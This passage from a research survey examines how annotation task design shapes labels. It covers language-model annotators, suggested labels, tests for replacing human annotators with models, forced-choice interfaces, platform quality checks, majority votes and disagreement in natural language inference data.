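| Choice of model | 3.25 | ±12.8 | 6.93 | ±17.7 |

The figures for task design include effects that differ from model to model. These effects must make up most of the figure for hate speech, because no design choice moved the average across models by more than 2.3 points.

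The design effect, a term from survey statistics, is the total variance divided by the variance from sampling alone. For offensive language it is 42.6 / 0.56, or 76.7 with unrounded figures, and for hate speech it is 110.6. Researchers use the design effect to work out how much information a sample contains. For offensive language, dividing 3,000 by 76.7 gives 39, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 39 randomly chosen tweets with no other source of error.

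The design effect is this large partly because the sample is large. With 300 tweets, the sampling variance would be ten times as large and the design effect would fall to between 8 and 9, even though the margin of error would grow slightly. The margins in percentage points are therefore a better guide than the design effect. They apply to a researcher who picks one of these seven models and one of the 12 designs at random. A careful researcher would have dropped Llama 3.1 8B, which often gave contradictory answers to the same prompt. None of the seven models is from Anthropic or Google.

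Reiter and colleagues also compared the models with the people in the earlier experiment, leaving out the designs that asked for confidence. The standard deviation across designs was 4.6 points for models and 3.3 for people on offensive language, and 5.1 and 2.7 on hate speech. The models were therefore more sensitive to design, but by less than a factor of two. The paper also compares design effects of 13 to 15 for people with the 76.7 and 110.6 for models. This comparison is less fair because the models' figures include the effect of switching from one model to another. The equivalent for people would be hiring from a different country or platform, which the human experiment didn't do.

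Comparing two groups or two years is safer than reporting a single rate. If the same model labels both sets of tweets with the same design, an error that raises both rates equally cancels out. But the error won't cancel out if the design affects the labels for one group's way of writing more than the other's.

### Wording, and what confidence scores can do

Reiter and colleagues didn't vary the wording of their prompts. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that model labels change even between prompts with the same meaning, mainly in tasks that call for interpretation. But *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment with 100 wordings of one rating task, from terse notes to 563 words of mock Shakespeare, in which the wording had hardly any effect on correlations. Both results can be true, because if a new wording raises every rating by the same amount, the correlations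 stay the same while the number of items above a given threshold can change a lot.

Order affects language models too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a task in which three language models compared two business models. All three language models' answers shifted to some degree when the researchers swapped the order of the descriptions. Ratings on many criteria also changed when the prompt asked about all the criteria together instead of one by one.

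Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace a comparison of designs as a way to identify doubtful labels, partly because the confidence depends on the design itself. All seven models reported lower confidence when the same tweets came in groups of six. Asking for confidence also raised the rate of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points. Stated confidence predicted human agreement poorly. On average, it differed from the actual rate of agreement with an individual annotator by 16 points for hate speech and 22 for offensive language.

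The detailed results support the use of confidence scores more than this conclusion suggests. When comparing a tweet whose label changed between designs with one whose label stayed the same, GPT-5.4 had reported lower confidence on the first about 93% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B about 70%, where chance would give 50%. Low confidence from a good model therefore helps to find labels worth checking, but the client can't use it to predict how far the overall rate would move under another design, or in which direction.

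Three runs of GPT-5.4 over the 3,000 tweets cost about $12 with one tweet per prompt and about $3 with six. At these prices, a researcher can afford to try several designs and report the range of results, which would cost far more with human annotators.

### Suggested and pre-filled labels

Annotators who check a model's proposed labels are prone to anchoring, which means staying close to the first answer they see. ImageNet's relabellers saw model predictions and so faced this risk, but there was no comparison group without predictions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a group.

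The study mainly used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators could give each quote any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "not wanting to get the virus", and five people labeled each quote. One group saw no suggestions. Another saw GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw them under "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth group saw the answer options with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

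Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% to as much as 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A client who looked only at agreement would conclude that the annotators had become more reliable.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. When people labelled the quotes unaided, "basing decisions on data" was one of the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotes out of 200. The count rose to 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels as text, which made it one of the more common reasons. GPT-4 also appeared much better, as its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

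Some of this change could be an improvement, since people easily overlook labels on a long list. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what a text reveals about its speaker. In large batches, the labels they gave were rarely wrong, but they missed about half of the cases in many categories. A model found some of the missed cases, such as an Italian speaker who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian.

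But improvement can't explain everything in the vaccination study. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from a Llama model, the annotators moved towards Llama's labels instead. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, just as GPT-4's had. The two models disagreed fairly often (the F1 score between them was 0.62), so they can't both have been right every time. The annotators evidently followed whichever model they were shown. They did as well as the unaided group on questions testing their understanding of the task, so they weren't simply clicking through.

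The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators spent 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though part of the extra time went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions. They were all online workers, and specialists might stick more firmly to their own judgement.

Seeing earlier scores can also help human raters use a scale consistently when their individual ratings are noisy, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which is mainly about models that score text. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* saw the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. This preserves an independent human answer and still lets people correct what they missed. However, it saves no labour on the first answer, and clients usually want suggestions in order to save that labour.

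### Replacing annotators with models

If people mostly confirm what the model proposes, a client may wonder why it should pay them at all. Models are fast and cheap, have improved quickly, and don't get tired in a second round of 50 tweets. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy tested four models on five subjective tasks in *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (2024). Merging the models' labels worked better than using any one model's, but no method came close to even a simple classifier trained on human labels.

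*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide when a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the person left out better matches the remaining people. The model beats that person if it does at least as well overall, after an allowance for its lower cost. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

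Two annotators labeled the street post "hate speech" and a third did not. If the model answers "hate speech", it beats the third annotator, because it matches both of the others while the third matches neither. It ties with each of the other two. If the model answers "not hate speech", it ties with all three.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that the majority answer is always the best one under this scoring. A model that reproduces the majority vote on every item gets a perfect score, even though it never gives a minority answer. The researchers suggest modifications for clients who care about minority opinions, but these are optional.

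At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with at least one prompting method. The results depended heavily on the question. In a dataset of skin-lesion photographs, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the test, which draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures agreement before and after. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than about 10%, with an allowance for chance. Across 18 models and up to 20 datasets, 35% of the combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 47% passed when each model used the prompting method that suited it best. Every model passed on opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a well-known hate-speech dataset.

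One of the datasets, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had reference labels that could be used to check the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, but none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test therefore seems to work well for questions with a clear answer, and a client whose model passes has good reason to use that model for them.

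The test works less well when groups of annotators disagree with one another. Omar and colleagues used it on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and four models passed when compared with all the annotators together. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. The test also can't detect mistakes that models and people share. For example, if the instructions wrongly exclude antisemitism from the definition of racism, a model that follows them as faithfully as the annotators do will pass.

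A pass also applies only to the designs that the client used in the test. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 29% of its datasets when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and on 53% when the researchers merged its answers to three different prompts. A client who tests a model on one tweet at a time and then sends tweets in groups of six to save money is using an untested design. The human labels also come from one layout, so a model that matches annotators who saw a single screen may not match annotators who answered in two rounds. Omar and colleagues found that the test often needs only about 100 items, so repeating it with human labels from a second layout would cost little.

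## Forced choice: one answer from a fixed list

Many labelling screens make people pick from a supplied list, without recording what else they would have said. The tests for replacing annotators with models still treat each human label as that person's verdict on the item. A forced choice can combine four constraints: a closed list, a single permitted answer, no "unsure" option and no way to skip. A client can remove each constraint independently.

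### Four reasons for the same click

Suppose four annotators see the post about people who "ruin every street they move into", and the only answers are "hate speech" and "not hate speech". All four click "hate speech", but each has run into a different constraint:

| Constraint | What the annotator thinks | Why they click "hate speech" | What the stored label hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | The post is prejudiced, but "hate" is the wrong word | It is the closer of the two labels | The list lacks a category |
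| One answer only | It is hate speech if it means immigrants and not if it means owners of holiday flats, and both readings are reasonable | Immigrants came to mind first | The other reading |
| No "unsure" | One label must be right, but only the rest of the thread would show which | They guess | The guess |
| No skip | Nothing, because half the text failed to load | The next item appears only after a click | Nobody judged the post |

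The dataset will show four votes and perfect agreement. Adding the label "prejudiced" would help only the annotator who wanted that word, and letting people tick both boxes would help only the one with two readings. That annotator isn't in doubt about anything, so an "unsure" button would misrepresent their view, though they might well use it. The annotator with the broken screen needs a skip button, because "unsure" would count as a judgement that the post is doubtful. (An option called "other" or "ambiguous" may cover none of these cases, as the commercial tasks in the fieldwork showed.)

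In their interviews with researchers, Harvey and colleagues called an item ambiguous if several labels could be correct and the instructions didn't settle which, and impossible if it gave too little information to label. The client has to write a clearer rule for an ambiguous item and supply more context for an impossible one. If annotators have only a single "unsure" button, the client can't tell which of these an item needs.

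Even when annotators can express doubt, the finished data may not contain it. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for finding unsupported claims in text written by language models, had four annotators check claims against articles. They could answer "Conflicting Evidence with No Clear Resolution" or "I Don't Understand the Claim", and each made up 1.6% of the labels. The researchers reported the first as "Inconclusive" and excluded the second from the analysis.

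People who are allowed to give a second answer don't always give one. Pyatkin and colleagues cite one experiment in which people added a second meaning when labelling words, and another in which people usually declined to add a second link between two sentences.

### Two ways to ask how sentences are linked

A discourse relation is the logical link between two sentences, such as cause, contrast or sequence. Often no word like "because" states the link, so readers have to infer it. Two sentences can also have more than one link. When trained annotators could give several labels to each of 300 sentence pairs from Wikipedia, they gave more than one label to 47% of the pairs.

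Pyatkin and colleagues used two methods to label how pairs of sentences are related. Online workers either inserted a connecting word or wrote a question that one of the sentences answers. Ten workers answered for each pair under each method, and each worker could express only one relation. After the researchers dropped labels with a single vote, about 2.2 labels per pair remained under either method. The two methods shared at least one label for 88% of the pairs, but all the labels matched for only 6%. Both methods evidently produced defensible readings, though often different ones.

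The differences come partly from what is easy to express in English. Someone who typed "however" then had to choose a more precise phrase, and "despite this" fits almost anywhere, so the connective method recorded too many concessions and too few contrasts. English also has no common connective for an example that comes before the general statement. In *Animal Farm*, the horse Boxer arranges to get up early for extra work, and the next sentence gives his motto, "I will work harder!" Workers who inserted connectives labelled the motto as a result of the early rising, while those who wrote questions could treat the early rising as an example of the motto. The question method also caused mistakes, because questions that began with "After what" confused people about which event came first.

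These differences carried over to classifiers. A classifier trained on labels from the connective method matched the most common label for 52% of pairs from European Parliament speeches, and for 47% when the researchers left such speeches out of the training data. With speeches in its training data, it matched only 34% of the labels from the question method. Changing the annotation method therefore lowered the score more than moving to an unfamiliar kind of text. Some of the drop to 34% may come from noisier labels, because workers agreed slightly less when they wrote questions.

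### A supplied list that widened the range of answers

Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, tested the closed list more directly. They started with nearly 6,500 sentence pairs. About ten people had already labelled each pair by typing any connective they liked. If the typed word had several meanings, a second screen offered more precise alternatives. In the new version, about ten people per pair chose directly from 28 connectives, each standing for one relation.

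| | Typed a connective first | Chose from 28 connectives |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of votes for the most popular label | 50.8% | 40.4% |
| Average number of different labels per pair | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The closed list produced less agreement and more variety than the typed answers. The researchers used a weighted vote to merge the answers for each pair into one label. The merged labels from the closed list included every broad category in their scheme, while those from the typed answers included only half.

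Yung and Demberg's explanation is that people who have to think of a connective tend to think of a common one, while the list reminded people of relations they would recognise but not come up with. Typed answers led to the labels "conjunction" (the "and" relation) and "result" about twice as often as answers chosen from the list. In a scene from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, for example, someone hears a groan and then, by the light of a match, sees a shape moving on the floor. The merged typed answers gave "conjunction", which is true but uninformative, whereas the merged answers from the list gave the relation in which one event precedes the other.

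Carelessness could also explain some of the extra variety. Workers for the original version had to pass a test, and the researchers twice removed people who did poorly. For the new version, they didn't retest returning workers or remove anyone during the work. The pattern held in 3,223 cases where the same person had labelled the same pair both ways, and all 60 people who had done enough work in both versions used more kinds of relation with the list. This rules out a difference in who took part, but low effort could still affect the two versions differently. Tired workers who type "and" every time make agreement look higher, while random clicks on a list of 28 make the answers look more diverse. Much of the variety is probably real, since for 71% of the pairs the two versions shared at least one label with a substantial share of the votes.

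The experiment shows that a more restrictive interface doesn't always reduce disagreement. It doesn't show that forced choice in general preserves disagreement, because each person gave one final answer in both versions. The list was also long and covered the researchers' whole scheme, unlike two buttons for "hate speech" and "not hate speech". In the ImageNet experiments, a list of rival labels did narrow the answers, but it replaced a screen that showed one label at a time, whereas the list here replaced a blank field. The effect of a list seems to depend on what annotators would do without it.

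### One person's doubt and differences between people

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, relaxed three of the four constraints at once. They recruited 480 people to label images of digits. For every image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9, so they could accept several digits or express doubt about some of them. Rejecting all ten put the image in a class for non-digits. (One annotator reported that some images had failed to display, and the researchers discarded those answers. A skip button would have served the same purpose.)

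The researchers turned each person's answers into percentages, counting "unsure" half as much as "yes". If someone answers "yes" for 7 and "unsure" for 1, 7 gets 67% and 1 gets 33%. The researchers averaged these percentages over about six people to get the image's soft label, a label stored as a distribution. They also tried counting "unsure" as much as "yes", which would make the split in this example 50–50. Models trained on the two versions differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy.

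Some of the images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and others from a set that software had generated to be ambiguous. On average, 14% of annotators marked at least one digit "unsure" on a handwritten image, and 42% did on a generated one. The new majority label differed from the official one for about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the generated ones. The official label of a handwritten image is the digit the writer meant, so it can be a 7 even if most readers see a 1. The official labels of the generated images came from a model.

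The "unsure" answers add information that a vote count lacks. On one image, the labels varied although nobody was unsure, which the researchers attributed to annotator error. On another, four of the six annotators were unsure. Models trained on the soft labels were less confident about images that more annotators were unsure about. But every annotator had the "unsure" option and could accept several digits, so the study can't show how much the option contributed.

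Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate doubt from disagreement by collecting ranges. On a scale of toxicity, each annotator sets the lowest and highest ratings they would find acceptable. The item's ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges. To score disagreement, the researchers take the share of one person's range that overlaps with another's and subtract the overlap expected by chance, which equals the width of the other range on a scale from 0 to 1. They then reverse the sign, so that higher scores mean more disagreement. Two invented pairs of annotators show how this works:

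| | First person's range | Second person's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are doubtful | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| Both are sure, with opposite views | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The doubtful pair's ranges overlap by 0.5, which is 83% of either range, compared with the 60% expected by chance. The sure pair's ranges don't overlap. If everyone had to give a single number, the doubtful pair might answer 0.3 and 0.8 and look almost as divided as the sure pair.

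Chen and Zhang tested the method on 50 Wikipedia discussion comments, rated for toxicity, and 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity. New annotators then rated the same items with either context, such as the earlier comment being replied to, or extra guidelines, which another group had written after discussing why they disagreed. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for comments and 21.4% for word pairs. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for comments and 22.2% for word pairs.

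These groups contained only five items each, and the researchers had picked them for their extreme scores, which would probably have fallen somewhat in any second round of ratings. But that can't be the whole explanation, because guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones. The researchers also simulated giving only the extreme items the help that suited them, which changed at most a fifth of all items. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but neither drop was statistically significant.

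One of the new guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Like the detailed hate-speech guidelines, such a rule can make ratings more uniform without changing anyone's opinion, so the original ranges are worth keeping. But ranges take time to collect. In *Simple Surveys* (2019), people took 40% to 80% longer to answer with a continuous slider than in the other formats, and to give a range, annotators have to set two positions instead of one.

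### How forced choice can pick the wrong automated judge

Developers increasingly use one language model to rate another's output, for example to flag toxic replies. They usually choose this judge by checking how well its ratings match human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can fail when human raters had to choose one answer but found several defensible, a condition called rating indeterminacy.

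Suppose people rate whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. Of these people, 20% would accept only "yes", 50% only "no", and 30% would accept either. If they must pick one answer, and those who accept both are equally likely to pick either, then:

share answering "yes" = share accepting only "yes" + (chance of picking "yes" when both fit × share accepting both)

= 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.35

Guerdan and colleagues write the general version as O = Fθ, where θ lists the share of raters who hold each possible set of acceptable answers, F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer, and O is the distribution of forced choices. The developer sees only O, and many combinations of F and θ produce the same O. For example, 35% would also answer "yes" if 5% accepted only "yes", 35% only "no" and 60% both, and half of those who accepted both picked "yes". Then 65% of raters would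 find "yes" reasonable, compared with 50% in the original example. The researchers prove that θ can be recovered from the forced choices only if the instructions provide an answer for every combination of acceptable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

To see how this misleads a developer, compare two invented judges, each of which rates the reply many times:

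| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Forced choice of "yes" | Find "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge A | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Judge B (picks "yes" when both fit) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Judge A matches the people's forced choices exactly, so the developer picks it. Judge B looks worse only because it breaks ties differently, although it marks the same answers as reasonable that people do. Suppose a platform wants to remove any reply that at least 45% of raters could reasonably call toxic. Judge B removes the reply, as the people would, but Judge A keeps it.

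In their published study, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. They report that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it by the sets of answers that people find reasonable. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity but ranked seventh on forced-choice labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on those labels, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

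These models are old now, but a newer model could still break ties differently from people. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had no human answer sets, only forced choices from existing datasets, so they had to assume how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of rates based on how the models behaved. The 31% is therefore the largest loss under these assumptions, and the loss with real annotators is unknown. When the assumed rate was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well. It compared the spread of human answers with the spread of the judge's answers over repeated runs, rather than their majority answers.

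The researchers recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe", or a "tie" when raters compare two chatbot answers. Alternatively, clients can ask annotators to select every answer they find reasonable, though this takes more thought. For data already collected by forced choice, clients can have a small sample rated in both formats to estimate how people break ties. In the experiments, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as having complete answer sets. Clients can then decide how to treat borderline cases, rather than leaving the decision to annotators who don't know what the label is for.

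### Does "unsure" invite low effort?

Clients who leave out such options often worry that annotators will use them to avoid thinking. Survey research gives some support to this worry. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) cites the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, who lists choosing "I don't know" as one way people save effort, along with answering at random and giving the same rating every time. Some people who choose it have a view and would give a useful answer if they had to.

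Pavlovic and colleagues take the opposite position. Citing later work on survey methods, they write that an "unsure" option doesn't encourage low effort and helps identify difficult items. Their own data fit this, since people chose "unsure" about three times as often on the ambiguous images. In *VeriTrail*, annotators rarely claimed not to understand. But both studies selected their annotators carefully. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 99% and excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and the four annotators in *VeriTrail* had passed a test. Neither study had a comparison group without such an option.

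Without an "unsure" button, a tired annotator can click "not hate speech" just as quickly instead of thinking harder, and the client is less likely to notice. The layout probably matters more than whether the button exists. In the digit study, "unsure" took as many clicks as "yes" or "no" and didn't shorten the task. A button that ends the item early is riskier, because answers that let people skip a question were more common in the hate-speech experiment by Beck and colleagues. A client could remove the shortcut by asking everyone who answers "unsure" whether the item lacks context or fits several labels.

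Annotators may also use the "unsure" option too little. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews studies in which annotators usually judged their own confidence well and using that confidence made merged labels more accurate. But it cites evidence that unskilled annotators overestimate their ability, so some of the people with the most reason to answer "unsure" won't do so. On platforms that ban people for "low-quality" answers, annotators who recognise their doubts may still think it safer to guess.

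## Quality checks and majority votes

Whether guessing is safer depends on how a platform measures quality. Annotators interviewed by Miceli and Posada said that software on all three platforms in the study scored people in the same three ways.

### How platforms score annotators

One check repeats an item that annotators have already labelled. If someone sorting photographs of flowers by colour gives the same flower a different colour the second time, the software counts the answer as "spam". Another check uses gold questions, which have a stored answer, and counts any different answer as a mistake. The software also compares annotators with one another and treats the most common answer as correct. Miceli and Posada based their account of this comparison partly on earlier observations of Mechanical Turk. They did not see the platforms' code, so it isn't clear how much each check contributes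 to a score.

Each check flags some careful annotators along with the careless ones. Repeating an item flags those who change their answers, as the people retested by Abercrombie and colleagues often did. Annotators with a settled minority view pass this check because they answer consistently, but they fail the gold questions and the peer comparison. The checks also miss anyone who has memorised the expected answers.

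A cut-off can also raise agreement by removing dissenters, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 annotators agree on 85% of the items. On the other 15%, 20 of them share a view that the client and the other 80 reject. If the gold questions are a fair sample of the items, the 20 dissenters score 85% on average. With a cut-off of 90%, about 40% of them will pass a test of 20 gold questions by luck, but only about 10% will pass a test of 100. Before anyone is removed, two annotators picked at random agree on about 95% of all items. After all the dissenters are removed, the remaining annotators agree on every item, and the client may mistakenly conclude that the instructions have become clearer.

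Peer comparison can make this worse over time. Each time a dissenter leaves, the most common answer gets a larger share of the votes, so the remaining dissenters match fewer of their peers and their scores fall.

Annotators also adapt to quality checks. Tasksource and Workerhub showed them an accuracy score at the top of the screen while they worked, and annotators wrote guides for one another that helped them stay close to the majority's answers. Five people who have read the same guide may give the same answer, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who answered independently.

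Some clients reward the expected answer instead of penalizing other answers. For MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017) labelled 1% of the items themselves and paid workers a dollar for each matching label. The bonus was meant to encourage careful work and may well have done so, but on debatable items it rewards workers for guessing the researchers' opinion.

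Clients can keep gold questions and still tolerate dissent if they choose only items that hardly anyone disputes. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal first collected 50 answers to each candidate question, kept only the questions on which more than 95% of people agreed, and set the pass mark at 75%. The dissenters in the example above would have passed, since they differ from the others only on disputed items. Even so, 40% of applicants for the main task failed an entry test of five easy questions, and the researchers later blocked 14% for low scores. Some of these people may have understood the task differently rather than been careless, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how many.

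### The arithmetic of a majority vote

After the checks, the client usually merges the remaining answers by majority vote, which stores a 3–2 split and a 5–0 result as the same label.

Suppose that 20% of all annotators hold a view about a post that the other 80% reject, and the client picks five annotators at random. The minority view wins if at least three of the five hold it:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
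- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The total is about 5.8%. With more annotators per post, the minority wins even less often, though the client is more likely to hear from at least one of its members:

| Annotators per post | Minority view becomes the label | Nobody who holds it sees the post |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 8.6% |

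Hiring more people therefore preserves the minority view only if the client keeps the vote counts.

The same arithmetic is the best argument for majority vote. If a question has one right answer and each annotator has an independent 20% chance of getting it wrong, the majority of five annotators will be wrong only 5.8% of the time. Voting therefore removes most of the errors on a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", but on "Is this comment toxic?" it may remove the opinion of a fifth of the population. The client can't tell from the votes whether they removed errors or a minority opinion.

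### Weighting annotators by their record

Majority vote also gives a random clicker the same weight as an expert. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that avoids this by estimating how reliable each annotator is. For every annotator a, it estimates πₐ(k, y), the probability that this person answers y when the true label is k. It also estimates pₖ, the share of items whose true label is k. The probability that an item's true label is k, given everyone's answers, is then:

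P(true label is k) = pₖ × ∏ₐ πₐ(k, yₐ) / Σₘ [pₘ × ∏ₐ πₐ(m, yₐ)]

Here yₐ is annotator a's answer, ∏ multiplies over all annotators who labelled the item, and Σ sums over all possible labels m. Nobody knows the true labels, so the calculation usually begins with the vote shares. It estimates each person's error rates by comparing their answers with these provisional labels, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

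Weighting answers by each annotator's accuracy can recover a good annotator's answer when the others outvote them. If two people click at random and a third is right 90% of the time, the random answers have no effect on the result. On a question with two equally common labels, the third person's answer gets a probability of 90%, even if the other two chose the other label.

The method treats a consistent dissenter much less kindly. Two annotators labelled the post about people who "ruin every street they move into" as hate speech, and the third did not. Suppose that half of all posts are hate speech and that each annotator has matched the estimated labels 90% of the time. The probability of "hate speech" is then:

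(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

Now suppose the third annotator thinks only posts with slurs or threats are hate speech, and has answered "not" to 40% of the posts that the calculation counts as hate speech. The 0.1 in the numerator and in the first part of the denominator becomes 0.4, and the probability rises to 0.97. The annotator's "not" now lowers the probability by less because they have given that answer to more of the posts counted as hate speech.

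This happens because the model assumes that every item has one true label. An annotator with a different but defensible definition can appear in it only as someone with a high error rate. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent once the true label is known, which is wrong for people who share a view. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes other alternatives to majority vote in a similar way, as methods that look for the "correct" label and allow for mistaken or untrustworthy annotators. The estimated error rates are still useful because they show the direction in which someone dissents. A client who looked at the third annotator's error rates could see that nearly all the disagreement comes from posts that the others call hateful, and ask why.

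### Sentence pairs without a majority

The best evidence that majority votes hide real disagreement comes from natural language inference, a task that seems less subjective than judging hate speech. Annotators read two sentences and decide whether, if the first is true, the second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) created SNLI, a set of about 570,000 such pairs. Workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence to fit each of three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the ground truth. The vote was unanimous for about 58% of these pairs. For 2%, or more than 1,100 pairs, the vote split 2–2–1, so no label got three votes.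 The researchers marked these pairs with a dash and left them out of training and evaluation.

Williams and colleagues used the same rule for MultiNLI, where 1.8% of the checked pairs had no majority, and wrote that these should not be used in standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024), an evaluation of language models, excludes such pairs from both SNLI and MultiNLI, and the SNLI page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has a reminder to filter them out before training. *MSciNLI*, a set of pairs from scientific papers, has a stricter filter. Software first labelled each pair based on linking phrases, and three experts then labelled 6,992 of the pairs. *MSciNLI* (2024) kept only the 6,153 for which the experts' majority label matched the software's.

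Leaving out 2% of the pairs has little effect on a model's score. Pairs decided by a 3–2 vote are a bigger problem because they stay in the test with a single label. In the parts of SNLI and MultiNLI that Nie and colleagues examined, the winning label got only three of the five votes for about 15% of the pairs.

### Whether the disagreement is reproducible

If split votes came from random slips, a larger group's ratings would cluster around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* with nearly 500 pairs from five datasets. Fifty people rated each pair by moving a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", and the researchers rescaled the ratings to allow for people who use more or less of the slider. They set aside ten ratings per pair and described the rest in two ways, first as a single cluster and then as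 several clusters if that fit the data better. They then checked which description better predicted the ten ratings.

For 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster, and where the two descriptions differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted better. One of these pairs depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. People evidently understood the verb in two ways, and an average of their ratings would fall between the two groups. Most pairs had a single cluster, so the usual assumption of one answer often holds. The researchers had also removed 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, which is itself a comparison with peers. If this affected the result, it probably made the disagreement look smaller.

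More context did not make people agree more. In a separate test, people judged single words, then whole sentences, then a sentence with its full paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Fatigue from reading more may explain some of the increase, and the evidence for separate clusters was no stronger with paragraphs than with sentences. Chen and Zhang later found that context did reduce ambiguity, but they measured its effect on the most ambiguous items, where missing information was more likely to be the problem.

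Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, all of them pairs on which the winning label had received only three of five votes. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Three examples, slightly shortened, show what a 3–2 vote can hide:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Original votes | New votes |
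|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols. | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

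The headphones and pistols examples support the view that disagreement is often error, since a larger group almost unanimously chose the answer that had lost the earlier vote. More votes would have fixed those labels but not the parachute label, because people really are divided about whether gliding with a parachute counts as falling to safety.

Some majorities may have changed for reasons other than the small number of votes. One of the original five votes came from the person who had written the second sentence to fit a particular label, so that label started with one vote. The new annotators also practised on gold questions and saw the expected answer whenever they got one wrong, so they may have learned a slightly different meaning of "definitely correct".

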